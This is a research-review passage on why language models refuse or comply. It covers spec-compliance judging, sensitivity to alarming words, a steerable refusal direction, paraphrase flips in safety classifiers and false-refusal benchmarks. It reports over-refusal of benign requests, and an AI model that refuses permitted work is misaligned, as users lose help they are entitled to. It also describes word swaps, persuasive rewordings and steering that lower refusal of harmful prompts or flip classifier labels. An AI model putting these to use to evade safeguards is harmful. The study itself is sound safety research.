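Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested in *SpecEval* whether a developer's model meets the developer's published standards, as judged by the same model. They call this three-way consistency because it compares the standards, the model's responses and the model's judgments of those responses. The score is the share of responses that the model judges compliant. GPT-4.1 wrote the test prompts, and the researchers kept 20 for each statement in the standards.

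| Developer | Statements | Prompts | Three-way consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 0.816 |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 0.759 |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 0.64 |

These scores don't show which developer writes the clearest rules. Each model was tested on different statements, and a low score can result from a bad response, a bad judgment or unclear wording. Google's statements also came from rules that its researchers wrote in 2022 for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, not for the Gemini models in the test.

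The wording caused some of the low scores. Under one OpenAI statement, models should try to prevent imminent physical harm but offer only a disclaimer and generic advice. Several models explained how to perform CPR, which can save a life, and the judges marked them non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the imprecise statement and the judges' overly literal reading of it. Explaining the rule's purpose might have helped, since reasons seem to help models in training.

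### Unclear text or unreliable judges

Disagreement between judges is good evidence of vague text only if the judges apply clear text reliably. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested this by giving six judge models the same conversation and rule, with the rule shown either alone or among 57 rules simplified from the Model Spec. The rate of reported violations differed significantly between the two settings for 65 to 79 percent of the rules, depending on the judge. Judges were almost always more lenient when they saw the full set.

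The researchers also counted how often a judge's verdict on a whole set of rules conflicted with its separate verdicts on the individual rules. Conflicts rose from roughly 10–30 percent of conversations with two rules to 40–80 percent with all 57. Some increase is likely even if judges are nearly reliable, because a judge with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on each rule would raise at least one in 44 percent of conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁷). The comparison of individual rules avoids this problem and still shows a clear effect.

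Changing either the judge or the text reduced the conflicts. Training one judge to be consistent lowered its conflict rate from 71 to 38 percent. In another experiment, the researchers kept the judge and used revised rules with explicit priorities and exemptions. The two best revisions removed the conflict in 18 and 21 percent of conversations and introduced one in 4 percent. Liao and colleagues conclude that both the judges and the text contribute to the conflicts. A kappa of 0.42 doesn't measure how vague the Model Spec is, since some of the disagreement probably comes from the judges' own sensitivity to wording and context.

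### Errors on clear cases

Unclear wording can't explain why a model refuses to say how to stop a Python process, because the rule clearly permits an answer. Zhang and colleagues found a similar error among their test requests. A user asked for code that used "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust. Some larger models refused, while smaller ones treated the request as harmless.

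A defender of the view could reply that vague rules affect clear cases indirectly. If graders tend to prefer refusal in borderline cases that mention violence, the model may learn to refuse any request that mentions violence. This is plausible, but the model would then be refusing clear cases because of a surface cue, and the vague rule would explain only how it learned that cue.

### Testing only the cases on which readers agree

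Researchers could separate the effect of the text from other causes by measuring flips only on requests where informed readers agree about what the text requires. Several people who know the document would independently label each request "refuse", "answer" or "the text does not settle this", and researchers would keep only the requests that all of them label "refuse" or all of them label "answer". Different readers should see different wordings of a request, so that one misleading phrase doesn't influence them all.

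Having more readers makes chance agreement less likely. If readers guessed at random between refusing and answering, three would all agree 25 percent of the time and seven only 1.6 percent. The readers should be people, because model judges may share the weaknesses of the model under test. Errors in scoring the model's responses could still add false flips.

Guo and Wolfe used part of this procedure to check the scoring guides for OpenAI's evaluation. People labeled sample responses as compliant or not, and a grader model judged the same responses. When the two disagreed, reviewers determined whether the guide, the grader or the human label was wrong. In separate research, OpenAI found that people agreed about 80 percent of the time with a model that ranked responses according to the Model Spec. That figure measures the public's agreement with the model's rankings, so it doesn't show whether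 informed readers interpret the text in the same way.

None of these studies measured whether rewording changes a model's decisions on requests that people agree on how to decide. An invented result can illustrate what such a test could reveal. In this example, a request counts as flipped if any rewording changes the model's decision.

| | Requests | Flip rate | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers agree | 800 | 10% | 80 |
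| Readers disagree or find the text unclear | 200 | 30% | 60 |

If the 200 disputed requests had flipped at the same rate as the agreed ones, 20 would have flipped instead of 60. The extra 40, 29 percent of all 140 flips, are therefore associated with unclear text. The 80 flips on agreed requests need another explanation.

The 29 percent could be too high, because disputed requests may also be harder for a model to understand. It could also be too low, because inconsistent grading of borderline cases may have caused some of the flips on clear ones. Researchers could test for that indirect effect by training one copy of a model on a vague version of a rule and another on a clarified version, then comparing their flip rates on the agreed requests.

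## Does refusal follow the wording or the harm?

When a model refuses a harmful request that contains alarming words, either the harm or the words could have caused the refusal. To find out how much each contributes, researchers have to change one while keeping the other fixed.

### Why ordinary benchmarks can't tell them apart

Most benchmarks don't allow this comparison, because their harmful requests contain alarming vocabulary and their harmless requests don't. Wang and colleagues found that word counts alone can separate standard harmful datasets from harmless ones. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) similarly reports that word patterns alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on data about toxicity and attempts to bypass safety training. The same method reached only 0.83 on sentiment, which depends more on how words combine. The invented keyword rule from earlier could therefore do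 well on many safety benchmarks.

Some tests keep the wording similar and vary the harm. Röttger and colleagues do this with contrast pairs. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) does it for current models with 47 sets of prompts about biological research, each describing the same kind of task at three levels of risk. These tests can show that harm affects refusal, but not how much wording affects it when the harm stays the same.

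In records of real use, requests that differ in wording also differ in other ways. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The three models, all from 2024, refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of the others.

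The paper calls the two groups semantically equivalent, but the researchers sorted existing requests by keyword and did not reword them, so the groups may have involved different tasks. This matters because refusal rates varied greatly by task, from zero for analyzing logs to 44 percent for making a system harder to attack. The published rates also imply that only about 5 percent of requests contained the listed vocabulary and that these produced about 13 percent of the refusals, so most refusals must have had some other cause.

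### The two-by-two design

A two-by-two design varies harm and wording separately, which gives four groups of requests. The table shows invented refusal rates for one model.

| | Alarming wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 96% | 80% |
| Benign | 40% | 10% |

Most requests in an ordinary benchmark are either harmful with alarming wording or benign with neutral wording, so it would yield only the 96 and the 10. A model that decided by harm alone and one that decided by vocabulary alone could both produce those figures. They would differ only on harmful requests in neutral wording and benign requests in alarming wording.

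The main effect of a factor is the difference it makes, averaged over the other factor. The average refusal rate is 88 percent for harmful requests and 25 percent for benign ones, so the main effect of harm is 63 points. The average rate is 68 percent for alarming wording and 45 percent for neutral wording, so the main effect of wording is 23 points. In this example, both factors affect refusal, but harm has the larger effect.

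An average can hide a difference between the rows. Alarming wording adds 16 points for harmful requests and 30 points for benign ones. The interaction measures this difference:

*p*_HA − *p*_HN − *p*_BA + *p*_BN = 96 − 80 − 40 + 10 = −14 points,

where H and B stand for harmful and benign, and A and N for alarming and neutral. An interaction of zero would mean that wording adds the same number of points in both rows.

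However, whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* also defines the interaction using odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Alarming wording raises the odds of refusal from 4 to 24 for harmful requests and from 1/9 to 2/3 for benign ones. Both are sixfold increases, so there is no interaction on the odds scale. A 14-point difference between the increases in refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that the model treats wording differently in harmful and benign requests. Refusal rates can't exceed 100 percent, so the same influence changes them less near that limit.

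In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested one model on all four combinations of harmful or benign prompts with or without alarming words. The model refused every harmful prompt under either wording. It refused 59 percent of benign prompts with alarming words and 8 percent of those without. Harm clearly had a large effect in that model, and so did wording when the request was benign. Because the model refused all the harmful prompts even without alarming words, the results can't show whether those words also pushed it toward refusal there.

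### Changing one word at a time

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of wording in more detail by changing one word in each prompt. (They are not the team that compared models' answers with the Model Spec.) They tested eight open models: five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and three small models from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families. They developed their methods on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, then applied them to the other seven.

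Each model usually answered each prompt ten times, so the researchers could measure changes in the probability of refusal as well as reversed decisions. Another language model judged whether the assistant said it could not or would not do what the user asked. If the assistant said this and then helped anyway, the response still counted as a refusal.

One experiment added an unrelated harm word to the end of 130 prompts that a public dataset labels harmful but that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. The refusal rate rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. Putting the word in the middle of the prompt had a smaller effect, from almost zero to 21 points.

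The word had no role in the original request, but the models may still have taken it into account when they interpreted the prompt. In a related test, the researchers appended strongly alarming words to harmless prompts, and in almost 99 percent of the resulting refusals, the model treated the word as part of what the user wanted. The experiment shows that one word can have a large effect, but it doesn't cleanly separate wording from meaning, because the word apparently changed the request as the model understood it.

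Replacing a word with a synonym comes closer to such a test. The researchers took benign prompts that a model had refused and replaced the word that contributed most to the refusal with a synonym that had no association with harm. As a control, they replaced a word that contributed almost nothing. Swapping the influential word lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model, while swapping the control word changed it by at most 2 points. The control rules out that any small edit would have had the same effect, or that refusals fell only because the researchers had started with prompts that were refused unusually often.

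It is less certain that the synonyms preserved the meaning. A language model proposed them, and no human annotators checked them. The researchers later used two models to check whether the original and edited prompts made the same request. GPT-6 Luna classified 61 percent of the influential-word swaps and 86 percent of the inert ones as the same request, and Claude Haiku 5.5 classified 79 and 97 percent that way. On the pairs that both models accepted, replacing the influential word still lowered refusal, but only by 2 to 16 points. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from small changes in meaning, so 2 to 16 points is the better estimate of the effect of wording alone.

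### A direction built from single words

Experiments on a model's activations had not settled whether a direction that seems to represent harm actually represents alarming vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues addressed this question by building a direction from words alone.

They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each consisting of a harm word and a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For every prompt *p* and pair *w*, they made one version of the prompt ending in the harm word and one ending in the neutral word. They recorded the activations just before the model's response and subtracted:

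*D*_pw = *h*_harm − *h*_neutral.

The subtraction removes whatever the two versions have in common, including the prompt itself and any effect of having an extra word at the end. Because every prompt occurs with every pair, the researchers could then split each difference into four parts,

*D*_pw = μ + *A*_p + *B*_w + *I*_pw.

Here μ is the average shift over all combinations, *A*_p is the part specific to the prompt, *B*_w is the part specific to the word, and *I*_pw is the remainder.

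In an invented example where each shift is a single number instead of a long list of activations, two harm words shift the first prompt by 5 and 3 and the second prompt by 3 and 1. The average shift μ is 3. The first prompt adds 1 to that average and the second subtracts 1. The first word also adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. These parts add up exactly to all four shifts, so *I*_pw is zero in every case. If the harm words pushed the activations in unrelated directions, the shifts would mostly cancel out and μ would be close to zero.

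In the Qwen model used for development, different harm words moved the activations in much the same direction. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.96 with μ. The direction μ accounted for 30 percent of the squared size of the shifts, compared with 15 percent for differences between words.

The researchers also checked that the direction μ wasn't specific to the examples they used to build it. They recomputed μ from some of the prompts and words and tested it on combinations of other prompts and words. The harm word moved the activations along μ in 95 percent of these combinations, and larger movements tended to come with larger increases in refusal (rank correlation 0.65).

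Although the direction was derived from isolated words, it also responded to context. Safe and unsafe XSTest questions often share the word "kill", yet their scores along the direction separated them with an AUROC of at least 0.94. The direction may therefore roughly measure how close the model is to refusing, which depends on the request's meaning as well as its wording. The scores were measured at the end of the prompt, which supports this reading because Zhao and colleagues had found that activations there group by refusal more than by harm.

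To test whether the direction affects behavior, the researchers steered the models along it. Subtracting 1.5 times μ from prompts with an added harm word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points, undoing 41 to 92 percent of the word's effect. Adding the same amount to the original prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Subtracting or adding half as much had similar but smaller effects.

Random directions of equal length changed refusal by at most 2 points. The researchers also strengthened a random direction until it disturbed the model's predictions on benign prompts as much as μ did, and it still affected refusal less than μ. This is good evidence that the shift caused by a harm word helps produce the refusal, rather than being a side effect of reading the word.

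### Tests on unseen words and prompts

The researchers also used the direction to score ordinary words. They appended each of 71,583 words to a set of benign prompts that the Qwen model tended to refuse, and recorded how far the word moved the activations along μ. They made similar tables for the other seven models.

To test whether the scores predict refusals on prompts that weren't used to compute them, the researchers drew 40 words from across each model's table and appended them to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. Refusal rates were 32 to 71 percentage points higher with the highest-scoring words than with the lowest-scoring ones. The rank correlation between a word's score and its effect on refusal ranged from 0.54 in Llama to 0.96 in the smallest Qwen model.

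Another test replaced one word of a natural prompt, using the tables to choose which. The results below are for benign OR-Bench prompts that most of the models refused, shown beside the results of the earlier experiment with appended words.

| Model | Rise in refusal after appending a harm word | Initial refusal of benign prompts | Fall after replacing the highest-scoring word | Fall after replacing an inert word |
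|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 10 points | 33% | 14.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 38 points | 63% | 24.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 37 points | 93% | 27.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 46 points | 94% | 23.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 49 points | 90% | 28.7 points | 5.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29 points | 13% | 5.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 18 points | 88% | 26.1 points | 2.3 points |
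| Phi-4-mini | 11 points | 48% | 20.4 points | 3.3 points |

The largest Qwen model was among the most sensitive to wording in both experiments, so size alone did not solve the problem within this range. But even after the replacement, it refused about 61 percent of the benign prompts, so the rest of the sentence or the topic must have been enough to produce most of its false refusals. Xue and colleagues had similarly found that rewording a request had little effect as long as the people, objects and actions stayed the same.

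The judges accepted these substitutions as the same request less often than the earlier ones. GPT-6 Luna accepted 33 percent and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 53 percent. On the pairs that both accepted, the refusal rate fell by 5 to 20 percentage points.

Similar substitutions also lowered refusal of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points, or by 1 to 10 points when both judges agreed that the substitution hadn't changed the request. Sensitivity to vocabulary can therefore contribute to models complying with harmful requests as well as refusing harmless ones.

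The other models' tables agreed only partly with that of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.76. Zhang and colleagues did not examine how the models were trained, so they can't say whether refusal training created the sensitivity. They tested only English prompts and no model above 27 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the leading closed models is unknown.

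### When a stated purpose raises refusals

A phrase with no alarming words can still affect whether a model refuses. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, a 2025 post, tested four models on the harmless task of turning harmful queries into safe paraphrases. Each model was run three times on the same 100 items. Adding "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave worse or incomplete answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task.

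This was a small test of one phrase, and the models are now old. Campbell and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger collection of security requests. Models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which the user claimed to be authorized, for example by mentioning the defending team, and 11.6 percent of the others. Among requests with attack vocabulary, they refused 50.0 percent with such a claim and 28.7 percent without one.

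Users may have mentioned their authorization mainly when a task was sensitive, which would produce a difference in refusal rates even if the mention had no effect. To test this, the researchers removed the claims of authorization and resubmitted the same tasks. The refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent, so the claims probably caused much of the difference.

Stating a legitimate purpose shouldn't make a request more harmful, and under a rule about intent it might make the request less harmful. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers who use them as a pretext. If so, the claim is a surface cue. A model can't verify the claim, so ignoring it would be reasonable, but ignoring it wouldn't explain why refusals increased.

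Zhang and colleagues also tested 24 hand-picked words meant to sound reassuring, in groups that suggested settings such as education, professional work or authorization. None of the groups lowered refusal, and words that suggested containment raised it by 7.5 points.

### A threshold model

Harm has a large effect on refusal, yet one synonym can sometimes change the decision. The earlier threshold rule, *h* > θ, can account for both findings if it also includes wording and chance. None of the studies above proposed the rule in this form, so this is an interpretation of their results.

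Let *w* be the shift that a request's wording adds to its harm signal *h*. The model refuses when the total, plus some random noise, exceeds θ. If the noise follows a standard bell curve, the probability of refusal is

*P*(refuse) = Φ(*h* + *w* − θ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of the curve that lies below *x*. Setting θ to 0 keeps the arithmetic simple. In the invented example below, neutral wording has a shift of 0 and alarming wording a shift of 1.

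| Request | Harm signal *h* | Refusal, neutral wording | Refusal, alarming wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 2.5 | 99.4% | 99.98% | 0.6 points |
| Benign but borderline | −0.5 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 38.2 points |

The wording adds the same amount to both totals. The harm in the clearly harmful request had already put its total far above the threshold, so the extra amount makes almost no difference. For the borderline request, the wording moves the total from −0.5 to 0.5, across the threshold, making refusal more likely than not.

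Psychologists have used the same idea to explain why people tend to believe statements they have heard before. Repetition usually has the largest effect on ambiguous statements. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalyzed two sets of experiments and found that repetition could be adding the same amount to every statement's plausibility on a hidden scale. Ambiguous statements would then show a larger effect only because that scale is converted into probabilities.

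A steering experiment by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough check of the threshold model for refusals. They pushed the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model away from refusal by the same amount on two sets of prompts. At the strongest setting, refusal fell 21.5 points on borderline benign prompts, from 88.6 to 67.1 percent, but only 4.1 points on harmful prompts, from 98.6 to 94.5 percent. Converted back to the hidden scale with the inverse of Φ, the drops are 0.76 and 0.60. The first drop is about five times the second in percentage points, but only about a quarter larger on the hidden scale. The threshold model predicts this if the push has roughly the same effect on every request. The result supports the threshold model but doesn't establish it, because the check involves one language model and averages over many prompts.

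Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, gives a way to measure the two parts of such a model. If *H* is the refusal rate on harmful requests and *F* the refusal rate on benign ones, then

*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*) and *c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)].

The first quantity, *d′*, measures how well refusals distinguish harmful from benign requests. The second, the criterion, measures general reluctance to refuse, so a lower value means more refusals of both kinds of request. In the invented two-by-two table, *d′* is 2.12 with neutral wording and 2.00 with alarming wording, so the model distinguishes harm about equally well in both cases. The criterion falls from 0.22 with neutral wording to −0.75 with alarming wording, so the model refuses more readily when the wording is alarming.

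Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found this pattern when they changed the system prompt and kept the requests fixed. They tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with eight types of system prompt. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasized refusing (average criterion 0.30) than when it emphasized answering (0.55). The type of prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect on *d′*. More specific instructions also made models refuse more, but didn't reliably improve how well they told the two kinds of request apart.

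System prompts are instructions, so the developer may have wanted the criterion to change. The result shows that context can change how readily a model refuses without much changing how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but it doesn't show that a single word has the same effect. The evidence on the newest closed models is also limited, because the researchers tested each on only 28 to 30 requests.

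One limit of the threshold model is that refusal rates depend only on the total *h* + *w* − θ. The rates would be the same whether an alarming word raised *h* or lowered θ, so the two-by-two design can't distinguish the cue explanation from its rival without evidence from inside the language model.

Second, a large enough shift can change the decision even on a clear case. When Zhang and colleagues appended ten of the most alarming words to harmless prompts that the Qwen model almost never refused, the refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words. That is a shift of roughly 2 on the hidden scale, twice the shift in the worked example. The model usually treated the alarming words as part of the request, so the harm signal may have changed along with the wording.

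How much wording matters depends on how many requests lie near the refusal threshold. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four large models on 300 requests about sensitive topics, each in its original wording and two paraphrases. The paper reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 percent and concludes that models are rarely ambiguous. But three responses per request can produce only rates of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so that range would be nearly empty however the models behaved.

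The number of requests with mixed decisions is more informative. It was 18 for Llama 3.1 405B, 32 to 38 for each of two Claude models, and 75 for GPT-5.2. These counts range from 6 to 25 percent of the set. A third of the requests were borderline by design, so mixed decisions are probably much less common in everyday use.

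## How often does rewording change the decision, and how much of that is noise?

Gondil's three wordings led to mixed decisions on 6 to 25 percent of requests, depending on the model. Three copies of a single wording might also have led to mixed decisions on some of those requests, because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose that a model refuses each of two wordings 90 percent of the time. Wording then has no effect, but a researcher who takes one response to each will see different decisions with probability

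2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

An 18 percent flip rate could therefore occur even if wording had no effect. Safety classifiers largely avoid this problem because they score a text instead of writing a response, and the same text gets nearly the same score every time.

### Safety classifiers and paraphrased replies

*Guarding the Meaning* tested six open classifiers that read a chatbot's reply and estimate the probability that it is safe. A reply that scores below 0.5 counts as unsafe. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a public dataset of toxic and harmless statements about social groups. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the replies, reworded them and judged whether each rewording kept the meaning. A reply counted as flipped if at least one accepted rewording received the opposite label. The table groups the flip rates by the original reply's score.

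| Classifier | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 and over) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Taken literally, the results mean that about half of the confident "unsafe" labels flipped under at least one paraphrase, while almost none of the confident "safe" labels did. That would be more dangerous than the reverse, because a harmful reply could pass after rewording.

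However, some of the paraphrases probably changed the meaning. On a benchmark of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64 percent of the pairs that Qwen accepted were close in meaning by the researchers' standard. Just a quarter of all pairs in that benchmark were close, so the filter should do better on sentences written as paraphrases. If 80 percent of the candidates kept the meaning, the benchmark's error rates imply that about 96 percent of the accepted ones did. But one bad paraphrase can flip a whole set, and the chance of at least one in a set of 15 would still be 1 − 0.956¹⁵, or 49 percent. One of the paper's examples rewords "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which lets some people in, and LLaMA Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 with the new wording.

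The same arithmetic applies to a classifier's own errors. If it mislabels each of 15 faithful paraphrases with an independent probability of 3 percent, about 37 percent of sets will contain at least one flip (1 − 0.97¹⁵). That is more than ten times the rate per paraphrase, and it would rise with more paraphrases.

The two left-hand columns may also rest on very few replies. The paper doesn't give the number in each band, but 5 flips in 14 replies would give 35.7 percent. With 14 replies, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 16 to 61 percent. The confidently safe band must contain at least 1,500 replies to produce a rate of 0.06 percent.

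Another experiment in the paper lets us estimate how common flips were overall. The researchers rescaled each classifier's scores by dividing ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) by a constant. Rescaling can't move a score across 0.5, so every label stays the same and the same replies flip. Yet the average of ShieldGemma 9B's three rates fell from 29.8 to 1.1 percent, because many replies with stable labels moved into the ambiguous band. After rescaling, all the flips were in that band, where 3.2 percent of replies flipped. So at most 3.2 percent of all replies flipped, with or without rescaling.

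The classifiers are still sensitive to wording. The researchers also wrote and checked a set of polite refusals by hand, so there is little doubt that they mean the same thing. All of the refusals are harmless, and LLaMA Guard 8B gave every wording an average score above 0.95. Large errors were rare, but 12 of the 19 paraphrases scored more than 0.9 away from the reference wording after at least one user prompt.

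### Training a classifier to agree with itself

The researchers then fine-tuned the classifiers to score paraphrases alike, without using any human labels. For a set of *n* paraphrases with scores *p*ᵢ, they chose a single target *t* and minimized

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ |*p*ᵢ − *t*|.

The results depended on the target. Using the mean made flips rare, but scores drifted upward until some classifiers rated nothing confidently unsafe, and accuracy fell. Using the median also lowered accuracy.

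The researchers' preferred target depends on the skew of the scores, measured in log-odds. The target is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few score much lower, and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric.

Suppose five paraphrases score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90. Using their mean, 0.55, as the training target would teach the classifier to call all five safe. Because the scores have a long upper tail, the preferred method instead uses the 25th percentile, 0.35, which would teach the classifier to call all five unsafe. Neither target depends on whether the reply is actually unsafe.

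The next table shows the preferred method's results. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a test with human safety labels. The flip rates are split at 0.5, which avoids the thin bands.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Flips among replies labeled unsafe | Flips among replies labeled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 72.5% → 74.5% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 68.7% → 72.0% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
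| Granite Guardian 8B | 80.8% → 82.9% | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 47.7% → 49.1% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.0% → 49.1% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% |

After training, all six classifiers flipped less often on replies labeled unsafe, and five flipped more often on replies labeled safe. The paper reports an overall reduction of 58 percent. This matches the fall in the unweighted average of the three confidence bands, from 36.1 to 14.9 percent, but that average gives the unsafe band the same weight as the much larger safe band. For ShieldGemma 9B, the 3.2 percent ceiling implies that at most 3.7 percent of replies were labeled unsafe. If that share stayed the same after training, the overall flip rate would have fallen only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent.

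Accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points in five classifiers, so the training did more than shift all scores in the same direction. ShieldGemma still mislabeled about half of the test replies, so consistency alone does not ensure accuracy.

To test generalization, the researchers paraphrased replies in styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Training again reduced flips among confidently unsafe replies in all six classifiers, but it increased flips among confidently safe replies in three. The largest increase was in Granite Guardian 8B, from 18.9 to 26.9 percent. Training had made these three classifiers more consistent on ordinary paraphrases, but not across styles in general.

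### Harmful requests in twenty rewordings

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of rewording for chat models, though it is now more than two years old. The team, which is not the one that audited the Model Spec, wrote 440 harmful requests, ten for each of 44 topics, and produced 20 altered versions of each request. The eight models they tested fulfilled between 16 and 68 percent of the original requests. The table shows how many percentage points each class of rewording added to that rate. The averages are calculated from the published results for each model.

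| Class of rewording | Number of rewordings | Average change | Range across models and rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 6 | +5 | −13 to +30 |
| Persuasion | 5 | +38 | 0 to +67 |
| Encoding | 4 | −33 | −68 to +16 |
| Other languages | 5 | +4 | −58 to +60 |

Persuasion had by far the most consistent effect. It is also the least clear case of rewording that preserves meaning, because the persuasive versions add reasons for the request, which could matter under a rule about intent.

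The average effect of language is small because large effects in opposite directions offset each other. Some models fulfilled far more harmful requests in less widely used languages, while others fulfilled far fewer, apparently because they couldn't understand the requests. The researchers counted nonsense replies as refusals, which also explains most of the drop in fulfilled requests when the requests were encoded. These drops don't indicate better safety, because a model that can't understand a request isn't applying the rule to it.

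Every figure in the table comes from one response per request, with random sampling turned on. For a model that fulfills 30 percent of requests, chance alone could shift the difference between two such rates by about 6 points either way. About half of the 48 writing-style results are no larger than that, but most of the persuasion effects are much larger.

These are also net changes, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. If rewording 100 requests turns 20 refusals into answers and 15 answers into refusals, the fulfillment rate rises by only 5 points, although 35 decisions changed. The flip rate is therefore at least as large as the net change. Scoring errors probably matter less here, since the judge model agreed well with human labels (kappa of 0.81).

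### Benign requests, alone and in conversation

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures for false refusal. This is not the team behind OpenAI's safe-completion training. Their benchmark, XSB, extends the design of XSTest to 340 safe prompts of 12 types and 240 unsafe ones. They read every response themselves and set the models to choose the most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness.

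DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9 percent of the safe prompts and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4 percent. The rates were 21.1 percent for DeepSeek-Coder and 27.4 percent for Qwen2-VL, a small model for text and images. Fictional settings led to the most refusals of safe prompts. Qwen2-VL refused more than half of the safe role-playing prompts, such as a question about a mage's dream magic. It also refused the largest share of unsafe prompts, 91 percent compared with 81 percent for DeepSeek-R1, so part of the difference between models is how readily they refuse any prompt.

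Those rates come from different requests, but a separate experiment tested rewordings of the same requests. A language model rephrased prompts to contain fewer alarming words while keeping their purpose, and four older Llama models answered both versions. False refusals fell from between 6 and 13 percent to between 1 and 4 percent, while compliance with unsafe prompts rose by 2 to 4 points. Most false refusals therefore disappeared after rewording, a larger proportion than when Zhang and colleagues replaced a single word. But a full rephrasing can also make a safe purpose more explicit, and the paper has no control that rephrases the prompts while keeping the alarming words.

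The team also built a multi-turn benchmark, MS-XSB, with 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. Every prompt is safe within its scenario, such as a sentence to translate in a language lesson, but many would be unsafe on their own. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70 percent of prompts over the first five turns and 56 percent over all 20, which implies about 51 percent over turns 6 to 20. Qwen2-VL fully complied with just under 40 percent over the first five turns and 27 percent over all 20.

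This decline is weak evidence of inconsistency. After the first turn, the models received only the new prompt and up to four of their own earlier responses, without the scenario description. If those responses no longer made the setting clear, a model had little reason to treat the prompt as safe. A model that answered a prompt in the second turn and refused a similar one in the fifteenth may have responded correctly to different information.

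### How much remains in the strongest models

Developers report refusal rates for current models in system cards, the testing documents that accompany a release. False refusals on some topics have become very rare. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model refused 0.04 percent of benign requests about child safety, compared with 0.67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. On benign requests about disordered eating, the rate was 0.01 percent.

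A low error rate limits how often two wordings can disagree. Two decisions on a benign request can differ only if at least one is a refusal, so the chance of disagreement can't exceed the sum of the two refusal rates. If each rate is 0.04 percent, the limit is 0.08 percent. The limit is much higher for harder requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to get prohibited help with cyberattacks, which is an error rate of 8.5 percent. If two wordings each had that error rate, they could disagree in up to 17 percent of comparisons.

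Reducing one error doesn't always reduce the other. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra improved on both relative to GPT-5.6 Sol when tested on challenging requests. But in Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more legitimate ones. Some false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic gave the safety classifiers that accompany Claude Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because of the model's skill in cybersecurity, and expected them to block some benign uses.

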